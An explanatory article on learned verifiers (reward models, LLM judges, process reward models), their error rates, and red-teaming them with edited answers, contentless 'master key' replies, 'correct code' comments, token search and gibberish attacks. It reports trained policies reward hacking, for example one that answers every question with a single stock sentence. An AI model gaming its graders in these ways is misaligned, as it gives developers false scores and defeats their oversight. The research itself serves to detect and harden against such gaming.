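# Red-teaming a learned verifier and hardening it by running the code

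## What a learned verifier is and what it means to game one

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that reads a task and an answer to it, then returns a score or an accept-or-reject decision. Developers of large language models use verifiers to decide which of a model's answers to keep and, during training, which kinds of answer to make more likely. Every verifier makes mistakes, and a model trained on its scores can learn to produce wrong answers that score well. Researchers use the terms "gaming the verifier" and "reward hacking" for getting a high score without doing the task, whether or not the model intends to.

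### Why models learn from scores

A language model first learns by imitating text. Developers then improve it by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that went well, which requires some way of telling which ones did. Training produces too many attempts for people to grade by hand. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic for 500 steps with 256 answers at each step, and even that modest run produced 128,000 answers to grade. Longer chains of reasoning also take longer to read, and near the limit of expert ability, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

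Arithmetic has an answer key, so a short script can grade it. Essays and much of a coding assistant's work have no such key, so developers use learned verifiers, whose scores stand in for the judgement of a person who knows what they wanted. The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that every automatic check, even a test, is a proxy for human intent, and that this intent is rarely written down in full.

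### One task, four kinds of verifier

Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number after sorting, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has even length. A model submits a program that sorts the list and always returns a single element from the middle, and it adds the comment "handles all cases" above the code. On the list 3, 1, 2 the program correctly returns 2. On 4, 1, 3, 2 it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. The program is wrong for every list of even length unless the two middle numbers are equal.

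A scalar reward model is a language model with its final layer changed, so that it outputs one number instead of a probability for each possible next word. Some developers fit that number to labels of right and wrong. Others use pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and minimise

−log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

where R is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, this second objective constrains only the differences between scores. A score of 3 means nothing by itself, and a developer who wants a verdict on the median program has to pick a threshold.

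An LLM judge needs no training of its own. A developer prompts a general language model with the task, the answer and often a list of criteria, and a script extracts the verdict from its reply. The judge might trace the median program on a four-number list and find the fault, or it might repeat the comment's claim and accept the program.

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning instead of only the final answer. In a written solution to the median task, "sort the list" should earn a good score and "take the middle element" a poor one. Liu and colleagues explain that these models are trained on two kinds of step labels. Some record whether the step itself is correct, and others record how likely a solution that continues from it is to end correctly. The step scores are then reduced to one number. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used the last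 step's score for one family of models and the lowest step score for another, to match what each family had learned to predict.

These three are learned verifiers. In their basic form they are execution-free verifiers, which score code, or an agent's record of its work, without running anything themselves. A grader is an ordinary program that runs the submission, compares the outcome with the expected one and writes the score. For the median task, it would call the submitted program on several lists. Developers usually withhold some or all of those lists from the model while it works, and the withheld tests are called hidden tests. A grader is also a proxy, because the faulty program passes if every test list has odd length.

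### False positives, false negatives and the score-truth gap

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all wrong answers that are false positives. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of all correct answers that are false negatives. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so an FPR of 10% does not mean that 10% of accepted answers are wrong.

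Both rates depend on first deciding what counts as correct. For example, an empty list has no median, and the task does not specify whether the program should then stop with an error or return nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give another example in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive.

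Verifiers that match answers against a key tend to err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a matching rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The survey finds the same pattern in most studies, with exceptions for both kinds of verifier.

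A short formula connects the two rates to the number that a developer sees. Let a be the true accuracy, meaning the share of answers that are correct, and let p be the share that the verifier accepts. Accepted answers come from two sources. Of the correct answers, a fraction 1 − FNR gets through. Of the wrong answers, a fraction FPR does. So

p = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

and subtracting a from both sides gives

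p − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

The left-hand side is the score-truth gap, which is the share of answers the verifier accepts minus the share that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent relation for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose a model solves the median task in 20 of 100 attempts (a = 0.2) and the verifier never rejects a correct program (FNR = 0). With a false positive rate of 0.1, the verifier accepts the 20 correct programs and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The share accepted is 0.28, and the gap between that and the true solve rate is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. With a false positive rate of 0.9, the verifier accepts 72 of the 80 wrong programs. The share accepted rises to 0.92 and the gap to 0.72, although the model is no better at the task.

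A gap of zero between judged and true accuracy doesn't prove that a judge is reliable, because its false positives and false negatives can cancel out. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.1. It overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 0.75 and understates it when the true figure is above 0.75. At exactly 0.75 the gap is zero, but the judge still gets 15 in every 100 answers wrong, split equally between false positives and false negatives.

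### How selection and training find the mistakes

Developers use a verifier's scores in two main ways. The simpler one is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the system submits the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to train the model. In both cases, the model is usually called the policy.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact expression for best-of-N with an accept/reject verifier, where the system submits one of the accepted answers at random and counts it as a failure if there are none. In the symbols used above, and for a single task on which each attempt is independently correct with probability a, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

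[a × (1 − FNR) / p] × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The first bracket is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of success therefore cannot exceed the first bracket. For the median task with a false positive rate of 0.1, that limit is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%, and ten attempts already give 69%. With a perfect verifier, ten attempts would give 89%, and further attempts would raise the chance towards 100%. With a false positive rate of 0.9, the limit drops to 22%, barely above the 20% chance from a single unchecked attempt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already shown for unit tests, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that false positives impose such a limit whatever the computing budget.

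Many systems submit the single highest-scoring answer instead. Iyengar shows that, for large N, their accuracy then depends on how many of the answers at the top of the score range are correct. Good average accuracy in the verifier gives little protection. Suppose one answer in a hundred is a wrong program that scores higher than any correct one. The system will submit such a program about 10% of the time when it samples ten answers, and more than 99% of the time when it samples 500. Sampling more answers makes the system more likely to find correct programs, but also more likely to find wrong ones that the verifier overrates.

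Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes which answers the policy tends to write. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same task and the verifier scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each answer's weight in the update is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts at the median task include one correct program and one faulty program that the verifier accepts because of its comment. Two scores of 1 and six of 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct and faulty programs each get a weight of +1.73, and the six rejected programs get −0.58 each. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.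 In the next round both kinds of program are more common, and if a reassuring comment is easier to learn than the even-length case, the faulty kind may spread faster.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors, which affect correct or wrong answers with a fixed probability regardless of content, from systematic errors, which depend on the content. Random errors give the policy no pattern to learn. They shrink the average difference in score between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 1 − FPR − FNR, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and Gupta and Joshi find that they mostly just slow learning down. Systematic errors can reward a habit if the policy produces the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

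Real judges' errors look largely systematic. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. If eight judges each accepted half of all wrong answers, independently of one another, six or more of them would accept the same wrong answer only about one time in seven.

This is also why a false positive rate can rise during training even if the verifier doesn't change. The rate is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently writes. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong median program that has a confident comment and rejects every other wrong program. If 10% of the policy's wrong programs have such a comment at the start, the false positive rate is 0.1. If training raises that share to 90%, the rate rises to 0.9 and the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.72, even though neither the verifier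 nor the policy's ability has changed. The gap can be at least this large in real training runs. Tiwari and colleagues trained policies that scored above 0.9 with a process reward model while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

An error rate measured before training can therefore mislead badly afterwards. Lee and colleagues recommend correcting a judge's raw score by solving the formula for the true accuracy:

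a = (p − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

The correction is valid as long as the two rates describe the answers being assessed now. A developer who measured a false positive rate of 0.1 at the start, and later saw the verifier accept 92% of answers, would estimate an accuracy of 0.91, although the true accuracy in the example is still 0.2.

Gaming a verifier is an example of Goodhart's law, which predates language models and holds that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of the human and optimising against smaller models trained on its labels. Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the score given by the large model first rose and then fell. More training data for the verifier delays this decline, but the benefit grows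 slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the improvement a reward model can support grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it.

### Red-teaming and execution grounding

Red-teaming a verifier means searching for wrong answers that it accepts, so that its developers find them before a model learns to exploit them in training. Tiwari and colleagues did this with increasingly strong attacks, first editing solutions by hand-picked rules, then searching for strings that raise the score, and finally training a policy against the verifier. For a whole grading system, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that earn a full score without solving the task.

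Execution grounding means basing the score on what happened when the program or tool ran, instead of on how the answer reads. For the median program, this means ignoring the comment, calling the program on 4, 1, 3, 2, and comparing the 3 it returns with the expected 2.5.

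## Testing a verifier with edited and empty answers

The easiest way to red-team a verifier is to change an answer in a known way and compare the verifier's scores for the two versions. This requires no optimiser and no access to the verifier's internals. The score should stay the same if the change affects only style, and fall sharply if it breaks the logic.

For the median task, a tester could start with a correct program that has one branch for lists of odd length and another for lists of even length. Renaming the variables should not change the score, but deleting the even-length branch should lower it. The tester could also submit a single punctuation mark instead of a program, and the verifier should reject it.

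The method avoids most of the labelling that makes error rates laborious to measure, because the tester only needs to know how the new score should relate to the old one, not what score an answer deserves. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) traces the idea to metamorphic testing, which software engineers proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to establish.

### Invariance and sensitivity

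Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the two expectations into two rates. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on an answer x, and let T(x) be the same answer after an edit. Then

S = probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

R = probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), over edits that change the correct verdict

S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. A good judge scores high on both. A judge that accepts everything has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, and for each the average of S and R is 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that neither rate limits the other, so a judge whose verdict stays the same after many changes of style may still miss a broken argument.

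Sensitivity is related to the false positive rate but distinct from it. If an edit makes a correct answer wrong and the verdict doesn't change, the verifier either accepted both versions, which is a false positive on the edited answer, or rejected both, which is a false negative on the original. A tester looking for false positives should therefore start from correct answers that the verifier already accepts.

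When a verifier returns a number instead of a verdict, the tester can report the average change in score, or choose a threshold and count how many verdicts reverse. The threshold affects both rates, so Chen and colleagues ask every judge for a graded score, apply the thresholds themselves, and compare judges only at similar levels of invariance.

### Edits to mathematical reasoning

Tiwari and colleagues applied this kind of test to two open process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. They built PRM-BiasBench, a set of several thousand edited pairs, from ProcessBench, a collection of worked solutions in which people had marked the errors. GPT-4o wrote the edits and checked that each style edit kept the mathematics intact and that each damaging edit introduced the intended fault.

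Four of the eight edits change only the presentation, and the other four damage the reasoning or its fit to the question. The table gives the mean change in a solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a step | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Adding words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Removing words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
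| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Changing the numbers in the question only | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Inserting an unfounded assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Removing the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Style edits barely change either model's scores, with no mean change larger than 0.04. When the reasoning is damaged, Qwen's scores drop sharply for both altered numbers and unfounded assumptions, while Skywork's barely change for the assumptions. One reason may be that Qwen's score for a solution is its lowest step score, so one bad step is enough to make it low, while Skywork's is its last step score, which can recover after a bad step in the middle.

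An average score change can also hide insertions that the verifier missed completely. Tiwari and colleagues describe Qwen's score as either dropping by about 1 or not changing at all when an unfounded assumption is inserted. If every score followed that pattern, a mean change of −0.78 would imply that Qwen missed about 22% of the insertions. A policy in training could exploit those misses even though the average drop is large.

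The paper's text and table give conflicting results for solutions paired with unrelated questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with most of the changes near −0.8, and Qwen largely fails to detect it. In the table, Qwen has the larger average drop. The two accounts can't both describe the same scores. The table gives Skywork a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. The table's figures are safer to use, and they suggest that both models often accept a solution to a different problem.

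Some of the edits may not justify a lower score. If the later steps don't use the inserted assumption, the final answer is still right, so a verifier that estimates the chance of a right answer should lower its score little, if at all. A solution shown without its question may also be valid throughout. Errors may also remain in the data, because people reviewed only the pairs whose scores had changed by more than 0.5. If GPT-4o failed to damage a solution and then didn't detect that failure, the unchanged score would count against the verifier.

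Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. The edited pairs only partly support this, because a model whose score drops by 0.85 when the numbers in the question change is checking more than fluency, though unevenly.

### Replies with no content

An edit can remove the whole answer. Researchers gave LLM judges ten replies that didn't solve the problem, which they called "master keys". These included a blank, a lone ":" and stock openers such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them. The judges saw the question and a correct reference answer, and only had to decide whether the reply's final answer matched the reference. None of the replies contained a final answer, so every acceptance was a false positive.

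The average false positive rates that Gupta and Joshi list range from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.4%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. These averages cover all ten replies and five sets of questions, and the rates for the worst combinations of reply and question set were much higher. GPT-4o accepted one stock opener on 53.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank reply on 57.7% of a set of competition problems. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to compare answers with a reference, averaged 9.7% but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students.

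A check on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves, compare their own solution with the reference answer, and output "yes" when the two match, without assessing the submitted answer. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. It would also explain why the false positive rate of Qwen2.5 models was fairly low at 7 and 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 and 72 billion, where the models can solve more of the problems.

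Removing the question from the prompt tested the explanation, because it left the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, from 78.7% to 2.8% on the competition set and from 54.0% to zero on the AIME problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. The explanation also fits Llama-3-8B badly, because that model accepted replies with no content on 82% of the AIME problems, few of which it could have solved. For weaker judges, having a plausible reference answer in the prompt may be enough to produce a "yes".

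Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining a judge on contentless replies labelled as wrong worked much better.

### Superficial changes to code

The comment "handles all cases" on the faulty median program is the kind of surface cue that Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, and for each problem one correct and one incorrect program that people had submitted. They removed the original comments from these 2,000 programs and asked six LLM judges whether each program was correct. The judges saw the task and the code, but no tests or reference solution.

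The researchers then made six kinds of change, none of which affects what a program does:

- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment implying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- comments that describe the wrong task
- random strings in place of the variable names
- an added function that the program never calls

Adding the comment "correct code" raised acceptance more consistently than any other change. The table shows the share of Python programs that four of the judges accepted before and after this change.

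| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |

The comment makes each judge more lenient towards both correct and wrong programs. On this set, which is half correct and half wrong, Llama's accuracy rises from 66% to 71% and Claude's from 72% to 74%, because both judges had been rejecting many correct programs. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss that the judges also accept more wrong programs.

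The harm appears once most answers are wrong, as they often are early in training. For example, when Llama judges a policy that solves 20% of its tasks, it accepts 23% of the programs if none has the comment, and the score-truth gap is 0.03. If the policy learns to add the comment to every program, Llama accepts 50% and the gap is 0.30.

The other changes had smaller or opposite effects. Comments describing the wrong task made judges more likely to reject programs, and the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. Across judges and languages, these comments changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, up or down. The average change was 5.6 points for the beginner's comment, 4.3 for random variable names and 3.1 for a single unused function. Claims of expertise had little effect on most judges.

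Some of the weaker cues have a larger effect when they are longer or repeated. In further tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, random variable names of two or more characters made the judge more lenient, and longer names had a larger effect. One unused function had no consistent effect across the judges, but eight of them raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length in these tests. The distinction matters little to a developer, since a policy can easily learn to produce either.

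Larger models were no more resistant to the misleading task comments, which changed GPT-4o's accuracy more than GPT-4o mini's and Llama 3.1 70B's more than the 8B version's. Prompting the judge to write test cases first reduced these changes but did not eliminate them.

### Tests of newer judges

All of these verifiers date from 2024 or 2025. More recent models are much better at catching plain bugs, at least in one setting. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs written in Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs. The models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, so some of them missed few bugs partly because they reject designs readily. The comparison with the Python results is loose, because the tasks differ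 and the buggy designs contained real faults instead of misleading comments.

Bugs designed to deceive are a harder test. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites a judge that averaged only 55.4% accuracy when screening security patches with such bugs. A verifier's record on ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on answers produced under pressure to look right.

Presentation also affects newer judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that rewrites answers in fixed ways and checks whether the verdict responds correctly. They ran it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model, and no judge was reliable on every set of answers. On three sets, they tested changes to only blank lines, spacing or indentation, and on two of those sets the changes disturbed the judges more than paraphrasing did. They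 also edited records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke the grading rules. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet on this test, caught 11 of the 16 altered records, and each of the other three judges caught 14. Most of the tests used only ten answers, so one changed verdict moves a score by ten percentage points, and the ranking of the judges means little.

The judge's own instructions can have a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left the code unchanged and added cues to the prompt that asked a judge to choose the better of two candidates. A distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing generated tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. This is weaker evidence about gaming, because a policy doesn't normally write the judge's prompt, but it means an error rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

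The clearest recent evidence on sensitivity comes from outside code and mathematics. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits that either preserved or changed the correct verdict. Human annotators, not models, decided which edits changed it. With thresholds set so that the judges were at least 90% invariant, average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319, meaning that the judges missed about two in three of the changes that should have altered their verdict. All seven were more sensitive to edits that made a claim cover more cases than to edits that made it more certain, by an average of 0.121.

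Chen and colleagues also suggest why ordinary benchmarks can miss this weakness. On five public sets of labelled comparisons, simple predictors that used only surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. A judge can therefore match some of the labels by relying on the same surface cues that an edited-answer test would expose.

### What a list of edits misses

Such a test can find only the faults that its list of edits covers. To measure how much a fixed list leaves out, Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 read the description of each scoring task and devise edits to suit it, then compared the results with the fixed library of Dev and colleagues. How an edit should change the score depends on the task. For instance, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage.

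Across five scoring tasks, such as detecting toxic language or judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, the model produced 108 suitable kinds of edit, compared with seven from the fixed library. Its edits exposed faults in all five scorers, while the fixed library exposed faults in only three. For the faithfulness task, the researchers also ranked eleven judge models by how many tests each one passed, and compared this with a ranking based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852 with the model's edits but only 0.100 with the fixed library, so results from the fixed library were almost no help in telling which judge was better. The researchers used a panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts, with no human check, to decide which edits were valid, so some of the reported faults may be errors in the tests.

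A verifier that rejects all 200 answers damaged by one kind of edit could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.5% on such answers, at the 95% confidence level. Best-of-N selection or training can find failures that rare.

The edited answers may also differ from those a policy produces. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They suspect that tests on a fixed set of answers understate how often a policy in training will find exploitable errors, though they know of no direct measurement. Moon and colleagues also tested their six changes separately, while a policy can combine them.

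A list of test answers can easily omit something as simple as a reply with no content. Researchers began to study these replies after a policy in training stopped answering questions and wrote "Thought process:" almost every time, which its judge accepted. Starting from a few such phrases, they searched 1.5 million short texts for others with similar meanings. They found new ones, and GPT-4o accepted one of these on half of the school arithmetic problems.

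## Training and searching against the verifier

An optimiser can find faults that no list of edits covers, because it keeps any change that raises the verifier's score. The tester then checks whether the answers have improved. How much a developer learns from this depends on what the optimiser is allowed to write. Some methods search for strings of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes) that no ordinary model would produce. Others train a policy on the verifier's scores, as a developer would.

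### Searching for strings that raise the score

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, showed that adding one short phrase to a text could inflate an LLM judge's score for it. They found the phrase by attacking one judge, and it could then make other judges give the maximum score regardless of the text. Judges that scored one text at a time were much more vulnerable than judges that compared two.

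Tiwari and colleagues ran a similar search against process reward models, using the verifier's gradients, which show how its score would respond to a small change in the input. They started from solutions with faulty reasoning and looked for one sequence of tokens that raised their average score:

maximise over e: average of R(q, τ ⊕ e) − λ × Ω(e)

Here q is a question, τ is a flawed solution to it, e is the sequence of added tokens, ⊕ means adding them to the solution, and R is the verifier's score. The average is over all the flawed solutions in the search, so a sequence can't succeed by working on only one of them.

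The last term is needed because gradient search requires quantities that change smoothly, and the choice of a token is discrete. During the search, each position in the sequence instead holds probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Ω is the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p log p summed over positions and tokens, and it is zero only when every position has all its probability on a single token. Increasing the weight λ during the search forces each position to a single token, which produces a string that someone could submit.

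The researchers used eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024. The table gives the average score without added tokens and the best average the search reached with sequences of three lengths.

| Verifier | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

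The attack worked well only on the smallest model. The same 100 tokens also raised Skywork-1.5B's average score on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems from 0.305 to 0.924. On those solutions, Skywork-7B's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen-7B's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The evidence for a large effect comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and a few solutions, although the paper's abstract states without qualification that gradient-based attacks inflate scores on invalid solutions.

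Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Qwen-7B resists the attack entirely. They suggest that taking the lowest step score protects it, because tokens that raise one step's score may lower another's. But the result may be due more to a weak search than to a robust verifier. The search was meant to raise the score, yet it ended well below the score for adding no tokens. A minimum is hard to optimise with gradients because only the lowest-scoring step guides the search at any moment.

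The researchers also measured how far the high-scoring region extends around the tokens they found. For Skywork-1.5B, the region was 2.2 times as large as around random tokens, which they take as a sign that the weakness is easy to exploit. But Qwen-7B had the largest such region, and the attack on it failed, so the measure is a poor guide to how exploitable a verifier is.

An attacker can also work without gradients. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, using only the scores that the target returned. They applied a fixed substitution to the attacker's tokens before passing them to the target, so the target always saw gibberish. The main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

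GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts scored 17.5 on average. The optimised gibberish averaged 33.6 with one substitution and 43.8 with another, and it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of attempts, respectively. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5. The reward model therefore doesn't favour gibberish in general, and its weakness appeared only under optimisation.

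These attacks show the worst outputs a verifier could reward, but a policy in training might not find them. Zhang and colleagues switched off the penalty that developers often use to keep a policy from drifting far from its starting model.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025) had already used reinforcement learning to find poor answers that get high scores from large reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker wrote readable text and looked for answers that the target model scored highly but other reward models did not. This search is likely to miss any error that all the reward models share.

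### Training a policy against the same verifiers

Tiwari and colleagues next trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO. They used the score from a process reward model as the only reward and did not instruct the policy to attack the verifier.

With Skywork-1.5B as the verifier, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen-7B, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The abstract's figure of "above 0.9" fits only the Qwen run.

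AIME 2024 had 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. The policy could solve almost none at the start, so even a perfect verifier would have had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce. The runs therefore don't show that this policy would have learned to solve the problems with a better verifier.

To find out what the policy had learned from Skywork, the researchers reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average score to 0.472.

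total gain from training = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

loss from rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share of the gain lost = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the other 57% to content. The 57% is whatever remained after the rewording. It isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero and the researchers describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed. The 43% is also uncertain, because rewording the untrained policy's solutions might have lowered their scores too.

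In the earlier test with edited answers, rewording lowered the score of the larger Skywork-7B by only 0.02 on average. If Skywork-1.5B is about as stable on ordinary solutions, training exposed a sensitivity to wording roughly eight times as large as that test would have shown.

The policy trained against Qwen-7B stopped attempting the problems and answered every question with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen-7B looks for the first wrong step, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains none. The policy reached a perfect score within 100 training steps, although the token search had failed against the same verifier.

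### Self-play and the hidden-anchor audit

Wrong answers that look like ordinary solutions are harder to catch than a policy that repeats one sentence, which anyone who read a few outputs would notice. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced plausible wrong answers through self-play, in which one model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic problems per round and judged them without a reference answer. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair matched a preferred answer that the judge had accepted with one it had rejected.

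Zhou measured correctness with what the paper calls a hidden anchor, an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge has access to and that plays no part in training. Comparing scores with this key gives the score-truth gap at each stage. The key is reliable for these problems because every answer is a whole number.

After two rounds of self-play, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy had stayed at about 0.20. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was already 0.51 with the untrained judge, when accuracy was 0.21, and self-play widened it to 0.74.

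The newly accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. They didn't rely on padding, and on average they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before training. Zhou then gave the policy's answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run that Zhou considers the most conservative of the three.

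| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

The errors transferred to every judge, though less to Llama than to the others. Self-play also made Llama worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, reducing the gap between its acceptance rates for the two from 27 percentage points to 8. A policy trained against one judge can therefore learn errors that judges from other developers also miss, which limits what a panel of such judges can add.

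To test whether DPO itself or the training problems caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and data, but preferred answers that matched an answer key instead of answers that the judge accepted. With this oracle reward, meaning a reward that is always right, the gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat, so the verdicts caused the inflation.

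A judge can accept at most 100% of answers, so the score-truth gap can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. With a starting accuracy of 0.209, the ceiling is 0.791, and the observed gap reached 93% of it. Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, which it is only because it uses the accuracy from before training and so assumes that training doesn't make the policy less accurate. If accuracy and pass rate were measured at the same time, the bound would always hold by arithmetic.

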